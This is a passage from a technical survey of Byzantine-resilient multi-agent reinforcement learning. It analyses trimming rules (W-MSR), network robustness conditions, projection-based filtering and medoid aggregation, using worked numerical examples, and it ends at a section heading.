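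Convergence near the limit is useful when $\varepsilon$ is known and small. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) relates $\varepsilon$ to how much the honest agents differ. It covers deterministic algorithms for agents that minimise a sum of private costs, with either a trusted server or direct links between all agents. An error of $\varepsilon$ is possible only if removing up to $H$ agents from any group of $N-H$ moves the group's best answer by at most $\varepsilon$. If this holds, some algorithm achieves an error of $2\varepsilon$.

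With rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 and $H=1$, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1/3, because removing the 1 from the group 0, 0, 1 moves its average from 1/3 to 0. This is larger than the 1/6 found earlier because a Byzantine agent doesn't have to report 0 or 1. Suppose the honest rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and the Byzantine agent reports −1. The reports would be the same if the honest rewards were −1, 0 and 0 and the Byzantine agent reported 1. The honest averages are 1/3 and −1/3, so any answer is wrong by at least 1/3 in one of the two cases.

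Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved an error bound that depends on the communication network and on how much rewards differ between agents. Their result is compatible with the impossibility theorems because it allows some error. Wu and colleagues give each agent its own reward function, so Hairi and colleagues seem to have misread the analysis when they say it implicitly assumes identical rewards.

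Figura, Lin and colleagues proved that the honest agents' policies converge to a bounded neighbourhood of a local optimum. Lee and Panagou object that the size of this neighbourhood is generally hard to calculate. Without the size, the guarantee establishes little more than that the error is bounded.

An approximate critic can still lead to the right policy. If the estimated value of every action is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth and the best action is better than every other action by more than $2\varepsilon$, the agents will choose it. Lee and Panagou argue in their Q-learning paper that methods which reach only near-optimal values cannot guarantee optimal policies. This is true in general, but it matters only when the best actions are close in value.

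### What exact convergence requires

In Liu, Gupta and Vaidya's result, exact recovery is the case $\varepsilon=0$. It is possible if and only if removing up to $H$ agents from any group of $N-H$ leaves the best answer unchanged. The paper, which writes $f$ for $H$, calls this condition $2f$-redundancy. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Linear Regression* (2019) had earlier given a simpler sufficient condition. It shows that honest agents can minimise their average cost, despite a limited number of Byzantine agents, if a single point minimises all the honest costs. Part II of Su and Vaidya's 2015 report and *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) also use redundancy to make exact solutions possible without a central server.

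Agents can have quite different cost functions and still satisfy this condition. For example, some sensors might measure only an object's east–west position and others only its north–south position. The object's true location minimises every sensor's cost function, and if there are enough sensors of each kind, removing a few does not change the group's answer.

The consensus actor-critic has much less room for such differences. All agents use the same features and observe the same states, so each agent's reward determines a single best critic, and the team's critic is the average of these. If removing any agent leaves the average unchanged, the agents' best critics must be identical. Redundancy therefore requires all the honest agents' rewards to lead to the same critic and the same reward model. The rewards can differ only through random noise or in ways the features can't represent.

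If the honest agents' rewards are identical in this sense, each agent could learn the team's objective alone, because it already observes every state and action. Exchanging parameters would then serve only to average out noise. The assumption makes exact convergence possible largely by removing the need to exchange them.

A designer could instead create redundancy by giving each reward signal to $2H+1$ agents. If all agents can communicate directly, they can exchange these signals and accept the value that a majority of holders report. At least $H+1$ holders are honest, so the majority is correct. The agents can then compute the exact average of all the signals, but the rewards are no longer private. The method also needs the copies to match, and Liu, Gupta and Vaidya warn that noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve in practice.

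Lee and Panagou prove exact convergence for agents with private, differing rewards when the only threat is an edge attack. In that case, the agents only have to work out what their neighbours actually sent.

### Are private rewards to blame?

The impossibility would remain even if everyone's rewards were public, because the Byzantine agent in the proofs of Hairi and colleagues learns from its true reward. If all four agents could verify that their rewards were 0, 0, 1 and 1, they still wouldn't know whose reward, if any, to leave out, so the honest average could be 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

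Privacy does prevent the agents from recovering a different quantity, the average of all $N$ true rewards. If the fourth agent reports a reward of 1, honest agents can't tell whether its true reward is 1, which makes the average 1/2, or 0, which makes it 1/4. If rewards were public, every agent could compute this average without any messages.

| Rewards | What the attacker controls | Can honest agents recover the average of the honest rewards exactly? |
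|---|---|---|
| Private and different | Agents | Not in general |
| Public and different | Agents | Not in general |
| Private and identical | Agents | Yes |
| Private and different | A limited number of messages | Yes, on suitable networks |

The impossibility arises when honest agents have different rewards and don't know which participants are honest. Private rewards are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for it, but they make an attack more damaging because a Byzantine agent can invent a reward instead of being limited to its real one.

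## Discarding extreme values

An honest agent cannot tell which of its neighbours are Byzantine, but it can ignore the largest and smallest values they send. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a precise rule, weighted mean-subsequence-reduced (W-MSR), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). Many defences for agents that share parameters build on this rule, which replaces the plain average in the consensus step. An agent can apply it using only its neighbours' messages, without knowing the network's structure or which agents are suspect.

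### One round with numbers

The rule assumes that no honest agent has more than $H$ Byzantine neighbours, though the network as a whole may contain more than $H$ Byzantine agents. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

1. It sorts the numbers it has received and compares them with its own.
2. Of the numbers above its own, it discards the $H$ largest. If there are fewer than $H$, it discards them all.
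3. It does the same below its own number, discarding the $H$ smallest.
4. It replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and those that remain.

Suppose $H=1$, an agent holds 5, and its neighbours send 1, 3, 6, 7 and 40. The agent discards 1 and 40 and averages the remaining 3, 5, 6 and 7 to get 5.25. A plain average of all six numbers would be 10.33. If the sender of the 40 were Byzantine and sent four million instead, the trimmed average would still be 5.25.

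A more careful attacker might send 6.5. The agent then discards 7 and 1, and averages 3, 5, 6 and 6.5 to get 5.125. The false number now affects the average, but it can do only limited harm. If a Byzantine number above the agent's own survives, the agent must have discarded $H$ numbers at least as large. At most $H-1$ of those were Byzantine, so at least one came from an honest neighbour. The false number therefore lies between two honest ones, here 5 and 7, and is a weighted average of them: $6.5=\tfrac14\cdot5+\tfrac34\cdot7$. The same argument applies to false numbers below the agent's own, so every result is a weighted average of honest numbers.

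Some versions discard the $H$ largest and $H$ smallest numbers received, regardless of the agent's own number. Any false number that remains lies between two discarded honest ones, so the result is still within the range of the honest numbers.

This is enough to stop the takeover in the earlier example of five fully connected agents, where the four honest agents receive 1 for action A and 0 for action B. With $H=1$, the honest agents discard everything the stubborn agent sends that differs from their own estimates, and learn the correct values.

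### Which networks keep agents in touch

Trimming can also make honest agents ignore one another. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two equal groups in which each agent is linked to everyone else in its own group and to one agent in the other. With six agents, this gives two triangles joined by three links. If $H=1$ and the agents in one triangle hold 0 while those in the other hold 1, each agent receives one value that differs from its own and discards it, so no agent's value ever changes, even though there is no attacker.

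The network is well connected in the usual sense, since cutting it in two would require removing at least three agents, but no agent has enough links to the other triangle. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups, some member of one group has at least $r$ neighbours outside its own group. Here, every agent has only one neighbour outside its triangle, so the network is only 1-robust.

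According to *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024), honest agents using W-MSR will agree on a value within the range of their initial ones if the network is $(2H+1)$-robust. Suppose the honest agents with the highest number form one group and those with the lowest form another. The groups can move closer only if a member of one keeps an honest number from outside its group. In a $(2H+1)$-robust network, at least one group has a member with at least $2H+1$ neighbours outside the group. Up to $H$ of these neighbours may be Byzantine, and the rule may discard $H$ of the honest numbers, which leaves at least one. The condition is not necessary for every network, but *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) reports that for any $H>0$ there is a $2H$-robust network on which the rule fails.

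A small group of agents is not robust enough even when every pair is linked. Lee and Panagou note in their Q-learning paper that a complete graph on $n$ agents is $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust, where $\lceil n/2\rceil$ is $n/2$ rounded up. The smaller of any two disjoint groups has at most half the agents, so each of its members has at least $n/2$ neighbours outside the group. Meeting the condition therefore requires at least $4H+1$ agents, which is five for one Byzantine neighbour and thirteen for three.

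The condition is weaker if each attacker must send the same number to all its neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for when the whole network contains at most $H$ such attackers. For any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, either every member of one group must have at least $H+1$ neighbours outside that group, or at least $H+1$ members of the two groups combined must have at least $H+1$ neighbours outside their own group. Four fully connected agents meet this condition for $H=1$, although they are not 3-robust.

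Zhang, Fata and Sundaram proved that deciding whether an existing network is $r$-robust is coNP-complete for any $r\ge2$. Two badly linked groups are enough to verify quickly that a network fails, but no known method can efficiently confirm, for every network that passes, that no such pair exists. The number of pairs of disjoint groups grows from 28,501 with ten agents to about 100 trillion with thirty.

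A designer who can choose the links can avoid most of this work. *On Balancing Sparsity with Reliable Connectivity in Distributed Network Design* (2025) studies networks in which each agent links to $K$ others chosen at random. Large networks of this kind are almost certain to be $r$-robust if $K\ge2r$. For $H=1$, $K=6$ is enough, which gives each agent about twelve links on average. This method cannot be used for vehicles whose links depend on their positions.

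### Trimmed Q-learning

*Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) applies the rule to the tables used in QD-learning. Each agent trims its neighbours' values separately for each state-action pair, then makes the usual local update using its private cost. A remote controller chooses the actions, as in the original method, so a Byzantine agent can attack only through its messages.

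Their theorem assumes a fixed, $(2H+1)$-robust network in which every state and action keeps recurring. Let $Q^{i*}$ be the table that would be optimal for agent $i$'s costs alone, and $Q^{+*}$ the optimal table for the honest agents' average cost. The theorem states that, with probability one, every honest agent's table ends up within a distance $\rho$ of $Q^{+*}$, where

$$\rho=\max_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\lVert Q^{i*}-Q^{j*}\rVert_\infty$$

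is the largest difference between matching entries of two honest agents' private tables. If the team values of different actions in each state are at least $2\rho$ apart, the paper concludes that the agents learn the optimal policy.

The stated radius can be too small. Suppose four honest agents and one Byzantine agent can all communicate with one another, there is only one state, and $\gamma=0.9$. For two honest agents, action A costs 0 and B costs 1, and for the other two the costs are reversed. Each honest agent could avoid all costs by always choosing its zero-cost action, so its private table contains 0 for that action and 1 for the other, which gives $\rho=1$. The team's cost is 0.5 per step whatever it does, so both entries of the team's table are 5. If the Byzantine agent keeps sending very low values, the agents for whom an action costs 0 discard one honest high value along with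 the false low one. The honest agents then learn as if each action cost 1/3, and both entries settle at 3.33, an error of 1.67, which is greater than $\rho$.

A looser bound in the same paper does hold. It is the largest difference between two honest agents' expected costs for the same state and action, divided by $1-\gamma$. Here the bound is 10, which is no help because costs between 0 and 1 can't produce a table entry above 10. If the costs differed by at most 0.01, the bound would be 0.1, and a gap of more than 0.2 between actions would guarantee the right choice. The bound also applies to an honest agent that ignores all messages.

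Xie and colleagues reported no simulations in the 2021 paper. In *Communication-Efficient and Resilient Distributed Q-Learning* (2023), they added event-triggered messages, which agents send only under certain conditions. In 2026, Lee and Panagou tested trimmed Q-learning without this feature. Ten robots had to learn which pair should carry out each of six tasks at the lowest total cost. The network was 4-robust, more than $H=1$ requires, and in every round an attacker replaced the values on one random link with 10,000. Trimmed Q-learning chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks. Lee and Panagou's method, which compares copies of a message relayed by shared neighbours, chose the right pair for all six.

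A likely cause of the poor result is the way the task distributes costs. At most two of the ten agents bear any cost for a given pair, so the high values contain most of the information about which pairs are expensive, and trimming removes the highest values first. The false value of 10,000 can't be the direct cause, because an agent that discards one value at each end always discards it. The method may work better on other tasks.

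### Trimmed critics

Agents send far fewer numbers if they use a critic with shared features instead of a table. Wu and colleagues' 2020 method trims the critic's parameters separately, treating each one as its own consensus problem. It evaluates a fixed policy and does not learn a new one.

Agent $i$ chooses a trimming number $q_i$ at least as large as its number of Byzantine neighbours and less than a third of its number of honest neighbours. The network must also pass a connectivity test: after removing all Byzantine agents, and then any $q_i$ incoming links at each honest agent, some honest agent must still have a path to all the others. Under these conditions and with suitable shrinking step sizes, the honest agents agree, and the bound on their average squared distance from the correct critic approaches a constant multiple of

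$$\frac{D\,\delta^2}{(1-\gamma\kappa)^2},\qquad D=\frac{N^+}{\min_i m_i}-1 .$$

Here $N^+$ is the number of honest agents, and $m_i$ is the number of values, including its own, that agent $i$ averages after trimming. The quantity $\delta^2$ bounds the mean squared difference between the honest agents' rewards and their average. The parameter $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit earlier states receive for a reward.

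The error bound goes to zero if all the honest agents have the same reward. Otherwise it depends heavily on the network. With two Byzantine agents and every agent linked to every other, $D$ is 1/3 for eight honest agents and about 0.02 for 98. If each of the 98 receives parameters from only ten honest and two Byzantine neighbours, $D$ rises to 9.9. A larger $\kappa$ usually gives a more accurate linear critic when there is no attack, but at $\gamma=0.9$, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the attack term by 100. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend a small $\kappa$ when rewards differ widely or the network has few links.

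They tested the method on a navigation task in which each agent has a private target and moves at random. They report that the method learned the value function under attack on both a complete network and a random one.

Sarkar added trimming to a full actor-critic algorithm in 2023. Each honest agent takes its local critic step, discards the $H$ highest and $H$ lowest "states" among its neighbours, and averages the rest with Metropolis weights. Neighbours send whole vectors, and the paper does not explain how to rank them. One neighbour may have the highest first parameter and another the highest second. The paper also contains no experiments, so there is little evidence for or against this version.

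### An estimate above every honest reward

The main objection to trimming parameters separately comes from an example that Figura, Lin and colleagues published in November 2021. The example has two equally frequent states, $s=0$ and $s=1$. Honest agent $i$, for $i=1,2,3$, receives a reward of $i-4s$, so the honest average is $2-4s$. The honest agents fit the reward model $\lambda_1+\lambda_2s$, in which $\lambda_1$ is the estimate for state 0 and $\lambda_2$ is the change from state 0 to state 1. A Byzantine agent sends everyone $(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=(5,-10)$ in every round. All four agents receive one another's parameters, and the honest ones discard the largest and smallest value of each parameter. In the paper's simulation, the honest agents' estimate for state 0 ended up above 3, the highest reward any honest agent receives in that state.

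We can see why with a short calculation that assumes small steps. The false 5 is always the largest value of $\lambda_1$, so the agents discard it along with the smallest, which comes from agent 1. The group therefore learns $\lambda_1$ from agents 2 and 3, whose mean reward is 2.5 in state 0 and −1.5 in state 1. The false −10 is always the smallest value of $\lambda_2$, so the agents discard it along with the largest, which comes from agent 3. The group therefore learns $\lambda_2$ from agents 1 and 2, whose mean reward in state 1 is −2.5.

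In state 1, the two parameters are thus updated towards different targets. Since $\lambda_2$ changes only in that state, it settles when the prediction there, $\lambda_1+\lambda_2$, is −2.5. But the target for $\lambda_1$ is −1.5, so every visit to state 1 pushes $\lambda_1$ up in proportion to the difference of 1. Visits to state 0 pull it back towards 2.5. The two effects balance when $\lambda_1$ is 1 above 2.5, which gives $\lambda_1=3.5$ and $\lambda_2=-6$.

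| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rewards | 1, 2, 3 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Honest average | 2 | −2 |
| Estimate after trimming $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Estimate after trimming a table with one entry per state | 2.5 | −2.5 |

In the last row, the agents keep a table and the attacker sends the same predictions, 5 and −5. The estimates are still wrong, but they stay within the range of honest rewards. The extra error in state 0 comes from sharing $\lambda_1$ between the two states. This error grows when state 0 is rarer, and the estimate rises to 4.5 if state 0 gets one visit in three.

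In this example, the attacker's numbers do harm by causing the agents to discard a low honest value of one parameter and a high honest value of the other. The attacker's numbers never enter an average. The rule's guarantee still holds in every round, because each new parameter lies between values that honest agents have just sent. But the agents start the next round from the new parameters, so the range of honest values drifts.

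The four-agent network is only 2-robust, while the usual condition requires 3-robustness for $H=1$. It does meet the weaker condition for attackers that send everyone the same numbers, as this one does. The problem can persist in a larger network. If two more honest agents join with the same reward as agent 3, the complete graph has six agents, is 3-robust and meets the trimming condition of Wu and colleagues. The estimate for state 0 then settles at 3.25, which is still above every honest reward. The theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't rule out such an error because it guarantees only that the error is bounded. Figura, Lin and colleagues respond by having agents trim prediction errors instead of parameters.

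### Listening in one direction only

Trimming also unbalances the weights that agents give one another, which matters even when no agent is malicious. Suppose five honest agents all exchange values and receive rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, so the team average is 3. They use W-MSR with $H=1$ and give equal weight to every value they keep. The three middle agents discard the values from the lowest and highest agents, but those two keep the values from the middle three. In the matrix of weights, each middle agent's column sums to 1.5, and each extreme agent's column sums to 0.25. As the step sizes shrink, the group converges to 2, the average of the middle three rewards.

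Lee and Panagou object in their actor-critic paper that each agent filters its messages separately, so agent $i$ may discard agent $j$'s parameters while $j$ keeps $i$'s. The weights are then no longer doubly stochastic, and the agents' mean no longer follows the team-average reward. Some loss of influence is unavoidable when a participant may be Byzantine. But with five honest agents and $H=1$, the known limit requires only one honest agent to lose its influence, and here two do.

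The agreed value may also never settle. Xie and colleagues point out that convergence to a constant isn't guaranteed when the weights change over time and the weight matrices have no common left eigenvector. For example, suppose four honest agents have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a fifth, Byzantine agent is linked to all of them. The honest agents move towards 2 while it sends very high numbers, and towards 1 while it sends very low ones. By alternating between the two, the attacker can keep the agreed value moving back and forth around the true average of 1.5, though each swing takes longer as the learning steps shrink.

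In September 2026, Lee and Panagou compared trimming with later methods in a full actor-critic. Ten simulated robots had to form a circle around a landmark. They used neural networks and communicated over a $(2F+1)$-robust network. An attacker corrupted messages on one or two links next to one of the robots. Over five training runs per method, robots using the trimmed mean or the projection method of Figura, Lin and colleagues earned visibly less reward than robots that faced no attack. Lee and Panagou's own method matched the attack-free result. But it relies on every agent being honest, so the test doesn't show that it would beat trimming against a Byzantine agent.

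## Filtering by predictions and by whole vectors

Two families of defences avoid the mismatch that arises when agents trim each parameter separately, by treating a neighbour's parameters as a unit. Figura, Lin and colleagues reduce each parameter vector to its prediction for the current state, then trim those predictions. Other methods compare whole vectors by distance.

### One error per neighbour

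In the projection method of Figura, Lin and colleagues, honest agents take the usual local step and send the usual parameters. Only the consensus step differs. When agent $i$ receives a reward model $\tilde\lambda_t^j$ and a critic $\tilde v_t^j$, it works out the errors that would have moved its own models to the same predictions:

$$\epsilon_\lambda^{ij}=\frac{f_t^\top(\tilde\lambda_t^j-\lambda_t^i)}{\alpha_{v,t}\lVert f_t\rVert^2},\qquad \epsilon_v^{ij}=\frac{\phi_t^\top(\tilde v_t^j-v_t^i)}{\alpha_{v,t}\lVert\phi_t\rVert^2}.$$

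Here $f_t$ and $\phi_t$ are the feature vectors for the current step. This is the same calculation that lets neighbours uncover each other's private rewards, so the defence makes use of a privacy leak. Agent $i$ then trims these errors by the W-MSR rule and averages the rest. Finally it goes back to the parameters it held before its local step and applies the averaged error $\bar\epsilon$ once:

$$\lambda_{t+1}^i=\lambda_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\bar\epsilon_\lambda\,f_t,\qquad v_{t+1}^i=v_t^i+\alpha_{v,t}\,\bar\epsilon_v\,\phi_t .$$

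In the earlier example, honest agent $i$ receives a reward of $i-4s$ and a Byzantine agent always sends $(5,-10)$. Suppose all three honest agents hold $(2,-4)$, which fits their average reward exactly, and the step size is 0.1. The environment is in state 1, so $f_t=(1,1)$ and the honest agents predict a reward of −2.

| Agent | Reward | Sends | Implied error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | (1.9, −4.1) | −1 |
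| 2 | −2 | (2, −4) | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | (2.1, −3.9) | 1 |
| Byzantine | Unknown | (5, −10) | −15 |

With $H=1$, agent 2 discards the errors 1 and −15, averages the other two to get −0.5, and moves to $(1.95,-4.05)$. If it had trimmed the parameters separately, it would have moved to $(2.05,-4.05)$. That would have raised the first parameter and lowered the second, as though the agent had received two different rewards in the same state.

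This difference accumulates over many rounds. If the agents discard the largest and smallest of the four errors, their estimates settle at 2.5 and −2.5, as they do with a table. Trimming the parameters separately gave 3.5 and −2.5.

### What the attacker can still choose

A vector affects the receiver only through its prediction for the current state. In state 1, the vectors $(5,-10)$ and $(-100,95)$ both predict −5, so they have the same effect. However many parameters a model has, a false vector supplies only one prediction, which either lies between two honest ones or is discarded. With linear models, honest agents could therefore send each other two predictions per step instead of two full vectors.

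Ye, Figura and colleagues (2024) write in the journal version of the work, *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, that the method does not suffer from overestimation. This claim is too strong, because the attacker can propose a different number in each state. Suppose three states, $s=0,1,2$, are equally frequent and the reward model is $\lambda_1+\lambda_2s$. In every state, four honest agents receive rewards of 1, 3, 3 and 3, respectively, and a fifth agent is Byzantine. All five are linked, and the honest ones discard the largest and smallest error.

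In states 0 and 1 the attacker proposes a very high number, so the honest agents discard the 1 and learn 3. In state 2 it proposes a very low number, so they discard one of the 3s and learn 7/3. The straight line that best fits 3, 3 and 7/3 has a value of 3.11 at state 0, which is above the honest average of 2.5 and above every honest reward. Trimming the parameters separately does worse, because an attacker that always sends a very high $\lambda_1$ and a very low $\lambda_2$ raises the estimate to 4. Projection removes most of the extra error here, but some remains whenever several states have to share parameters.

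The method also makes agents agree more slowly. Ordinary averaging brings the agents' values for every parameter closer together at every step, while projection changes the parameters only along the current feature vector. When agents use tables, a disagreement about a state lasts until that state comes up again. Ye and colleagues call these updates more conservative, and prove that they converge to the same limit as the original algorithm when there are no attackers and the weights are balanced on average.

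Projection gives some protection even without trimming. In the earlier example of five agents choosing between actions A and B at a step size of 0.3, the stubborn agent got the others to choose B if the group took each action half the time, because the agents kept averaging their estimates of both actions. With projection, they average their estimates of an action only when they also learn about that action. Their estimate for B then settles at 0.45 instead of 0.625, and they choose A. But the stubborn agent still takes over as the step size shrinks, and only trimming prevents that.

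### The guarantee and its conditions

For linear models with shrinking step sizes, Ye and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the honest agents' critics and reward models stay bounded, approach one another, and end up in a bounded neighbourhood of the values for the honest agents' average reward. Their policies then converge to a neighbourhood of a point where the actors' average updates would stop if those estimates were exact. The proof requires three conditions besides the usual ones on features, rewards and step sizes.

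The first assumption is that at most $H$ agents are Byzantine. If two attackers both propose an error of 100 to agents that trim with $H=1$, the honest agents discard one of these values and include the other in their average.

The network must also be $(2H+1)$-robust at every time step. This rules out any group of fewer than $4H+1$ agents, including the four agents in the table above. It also rules out networks that are well connected only on average over time, which the attack-free algorithm allows. Large groups can meet the condition more easily. Ye and colleagues point out that in large random networks, robustness appears at the same density of links as ordinary connectivity of the same degree. By their formula, a random network of 1,000 agents needs about eleven links per agent to be 3-robust.

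Finally, each Byzantine agent's policy must converge, so that the honest agents' best response to it also converges, and it may change per update by at most an amount on the order of the actor's step size. This condition restricts only the attacker's actions, and its messages can still vary arbitrarily. It excludes an attacker that switches between two behaviours forever, and one that waits until the honest agents have nearly stopped learning and then abruptly changes its behaviour. With an actor step size of $t^{-0.9}$, the step size after a million updates is about four millionths. An attacker whose action probabilities could change by only that much per update would need more than 250,000 updates to go from never taking an action to always taking it.

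Designers can add links to a network and choose a larger $H$, but they cannot make an attacker's behaviour stabilise. Ye and colleagues do not assume in their simulations that it will.

### Why the agents stop near the target

Trimming removes honest errors along with false ones, and the attacker influences which. Any false error that survives is a weighted average of honest errors, so each update can be rewritten as an average over honest agents alone. Let $k_t^j$ be the total weight that honest agent $j$ receives after this rewriting. The honest agents' mean then learns from

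$$\frac1{N^+}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N^+}k_t^j\,r^j\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac1{N^+}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N^+}r^j .$$

In state 0 of the two-state example, agent 1 gets no weight and agents 2 and 3 get 1.5 each, which raises the average from 2 to 2.5. Disagreement between honest agents is a second source of error, because uneven weights carry it into the mean.

If all the honest agents receive the same reward, the weights don't matter. They always sum to $N^+$, so both expressions equal the common reward. The disagreement also dies out, because only differences in reward sustain it. The neighbourhood then shrinks to a point, as Ye and colleagues note. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the rewards differ. If the honest rewards in state 0 were 1.9, 2 and 2.1 instead of 1, 2 and 3, the same attack would shift the estimate by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

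The theorem does not give a useful figure in advance for the size of the neighbourhood. The proof keeps each actor's parameters inside a fixed box, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case the set of possible outcomes is the whole box. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about behaviour in a task where rewards differ widely, and the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

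### Tests with one attacker

Figura, Lin and colleagues trained five agents with neural networks on a six-by-six grid for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, using five random seeds. All five agents were honest in one scenario, and one agent was stubborn, faulty or strategic in each of the other three. They ran each scenario with $H=0$, where agents average every implied error, and with $H=1$. The stubborn agent took over at $H=0$, which confirms that projection without trimming is no defence.

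A faulty agent should be the easiest of the three to filter. The critics use a learning rate of 0.01, so with a feature vector of length 1, a frozen prediction that is off by one point implies an error of 100. Honest errors are rarely that large in this task, so the agents discard the prediction. The strategic agent is harder to filter because its models keep learning and can stay close to the honest agents' models.

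It is doubtful that the network in these tests met the theorem's condition. Figura, Lin and colleagues describe it only as directed. Five agents have 20 possible one-way links, and the network is 3-robust only if at most three are missing and no agent lacks more than one incoming link. If two agents each lack a link from an agent outside their pair, neither has three neighbours outside the pair, so the network is not 3-robust.

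The experiments in the journal version remove this doubt. Ye and colleagues linked all five agents to one another, which is just enough for $H=1$, and moved the task to a ten-by-ten grid. Each run again had 10,000 episodes, or about 22 hours at 7.9 seconds per episode.

- With five honest agents, the estimated and true team returns were close to each other at both $H=0$ and $H=1$, so trimming did little visible harm when there was nothing to trim.
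- With one stubborn agent and $H=0$, the honest agents overestimated their returns and ended up serving the attacker. With $H=1$ they estimated the returns better and pursued their own objective.
- Against one strategic agent, the researchers compared projection with trimming each parameter, both at $H=1$. The agents that trimmed each parameter overestimated the team's reward and could not learn an optimal policy. Projection gave better estimates and higher returns.

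The strategic test is the most informative because it compares the method with the defence it was meant to improve on. The result also matches the mechanism in the two-state example, where separate trimming inflates the estimates.

However, projection handled only a small part of each network. It requires all agents to use the same features, and a neural network learns its features in its hidden layers. The agents therefore applied projection to the output layer and combined the hidden layers by the older method of trimming each parameter. In the journal tests, each network had two hidden layers of 30 units. A critic had 900 weights between its hidden layers and 30 in its output layer, so more than 96 per cent of its weights were still combined by trimming. The strategic agent was not designed to concentrate on the hidden layers, and an attacker that did so might do more damage.

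All these tests used a single attacker. Testing two under the theorem's condition would take at least nine agents. The tests also used constant step sizes and non-linear models, so the results are evidence more about a practical variant of the method than about the theorem.

### Rules that judge whole vectors

A receiver can also leave predictions aside and ask how far apart the vectors themselves are. The medoid of a set of vectors is the member with the smallest total distance to the others. The geometric median minimises the same total but can be any point, whether or not somebody sent it:

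$$\operatorname{med}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert,\qquad \operatorname{gm}(X)=\arg\min_{y}\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert .$$

The soft-medoid is a weighted average of all the vectors, in which the weight of $x_i$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\Big).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how sharply the rule favours central vectors. As $T$ falls to zero the result approaches the medoid, and as $T$ grows it approaches the plain average.

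The table compares these rules on the same three honest vectors from Vaidya and Garg, $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$, $(\tfrac16,\tfrac23,\tfrac16)$ and $(\tfrac16,\tfrac16,\tfrac23)$. Their mean has 0.33 in every entry. A fourth, Byzantine agent sends either an absurd vector or a carefully chosen one. The table gives the value that each rule produces in every entry of the combined vector.

| Rule | False vector (10, 10, 10) | False vector (0.05, 0.05, 0.05) |
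|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Trimming each entry, $H=1$ | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Medoid | Copies an honest vector | 0.05 |
| Soft-medoid, $T=0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Soft-medoid, $T=10$ | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Geometric median | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The medoid rule discards the absurd vector but selects the careful one whole. The honest vectors are about 0.71 apart, while the careful false vector is only 0.64 from each of them, so it is the most central of the four. A central vector is therefore not necessarily honest, and the more the honest agents disagree, the more room an attacker has to place a false vector between theirs. Krum, a related rule, had similar trouble in the tests of Hairi and colleagues.

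The geometric median moves by the same amount in both cases, but in opposite directions. Each vector in effect pulls on the median with the same force at any distance, and the median sits where the pulls cancel. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by sending 10 million instead of 10.

### Medoids in a network of eight

*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) applies these rules to agents that learn in separate but similar environments. No agent's actions affect another, so a malicious agent cannot use its actions to disrupt the others' learning. The agents share both their actors and their critics, and an agent may choose one neighbour's actor and another's critic.

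The paper's robustness result concerns the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted vectors that can push the combined vector to infinity. For an agent that combines $n$ vectors, including its own, this is $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, so the combined vector stays bounded if most of the vectors are uncorrupted. The careful vector in the table is also bounded, but it still does harm. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that the breakdown point does not measure performance under attack, and that a real adversary would keep its changes small.

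The convergence proof assumes no attacker and, in effect, that all agents share the same best critic. If their best critics differ, copying a central vector changes the objective. For example, if the three agents with rewards of 0, 12 and 3 all received one another's parameters, the medoid rule would always pick the agent with reward 3. The group would then learn 3 instead of the average of 5, even though all three agents were honest.

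In the experiments, eight agents learned two simulated control tasks, making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run and balancing a pendulum. An adversary altered what agent 6 sent to harm its neighbour, agent 0. The adversary trained a virtual agent on a policy of its choice, then calculated the message that would pull agent 0's parameters towards that policy. One version of the attack targeted plain averaging, and the other targeted the median of each parameter.

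Each targeted rule did badly under the attack designed against it. The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward under both attacks and when there was none, while the medoid's performance fell under attack. But the adversary did not target the medoid rules, and Bhowmick and colleagues leave stronger attacks on them to later work.

The network was also unusually sparse. Its links formed two separate lines, one of five agents and one of three, and the attack could not reach the line of three. The four agents at the ends of the lines each had a single neighbour, so they had only two vectors to compare. Two vectors have the same total distance, so the soft-medoid becomes a plain average. The filter could therefore help only the other four agents, one of which was the target.

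### Limiting the pull of distant vectors

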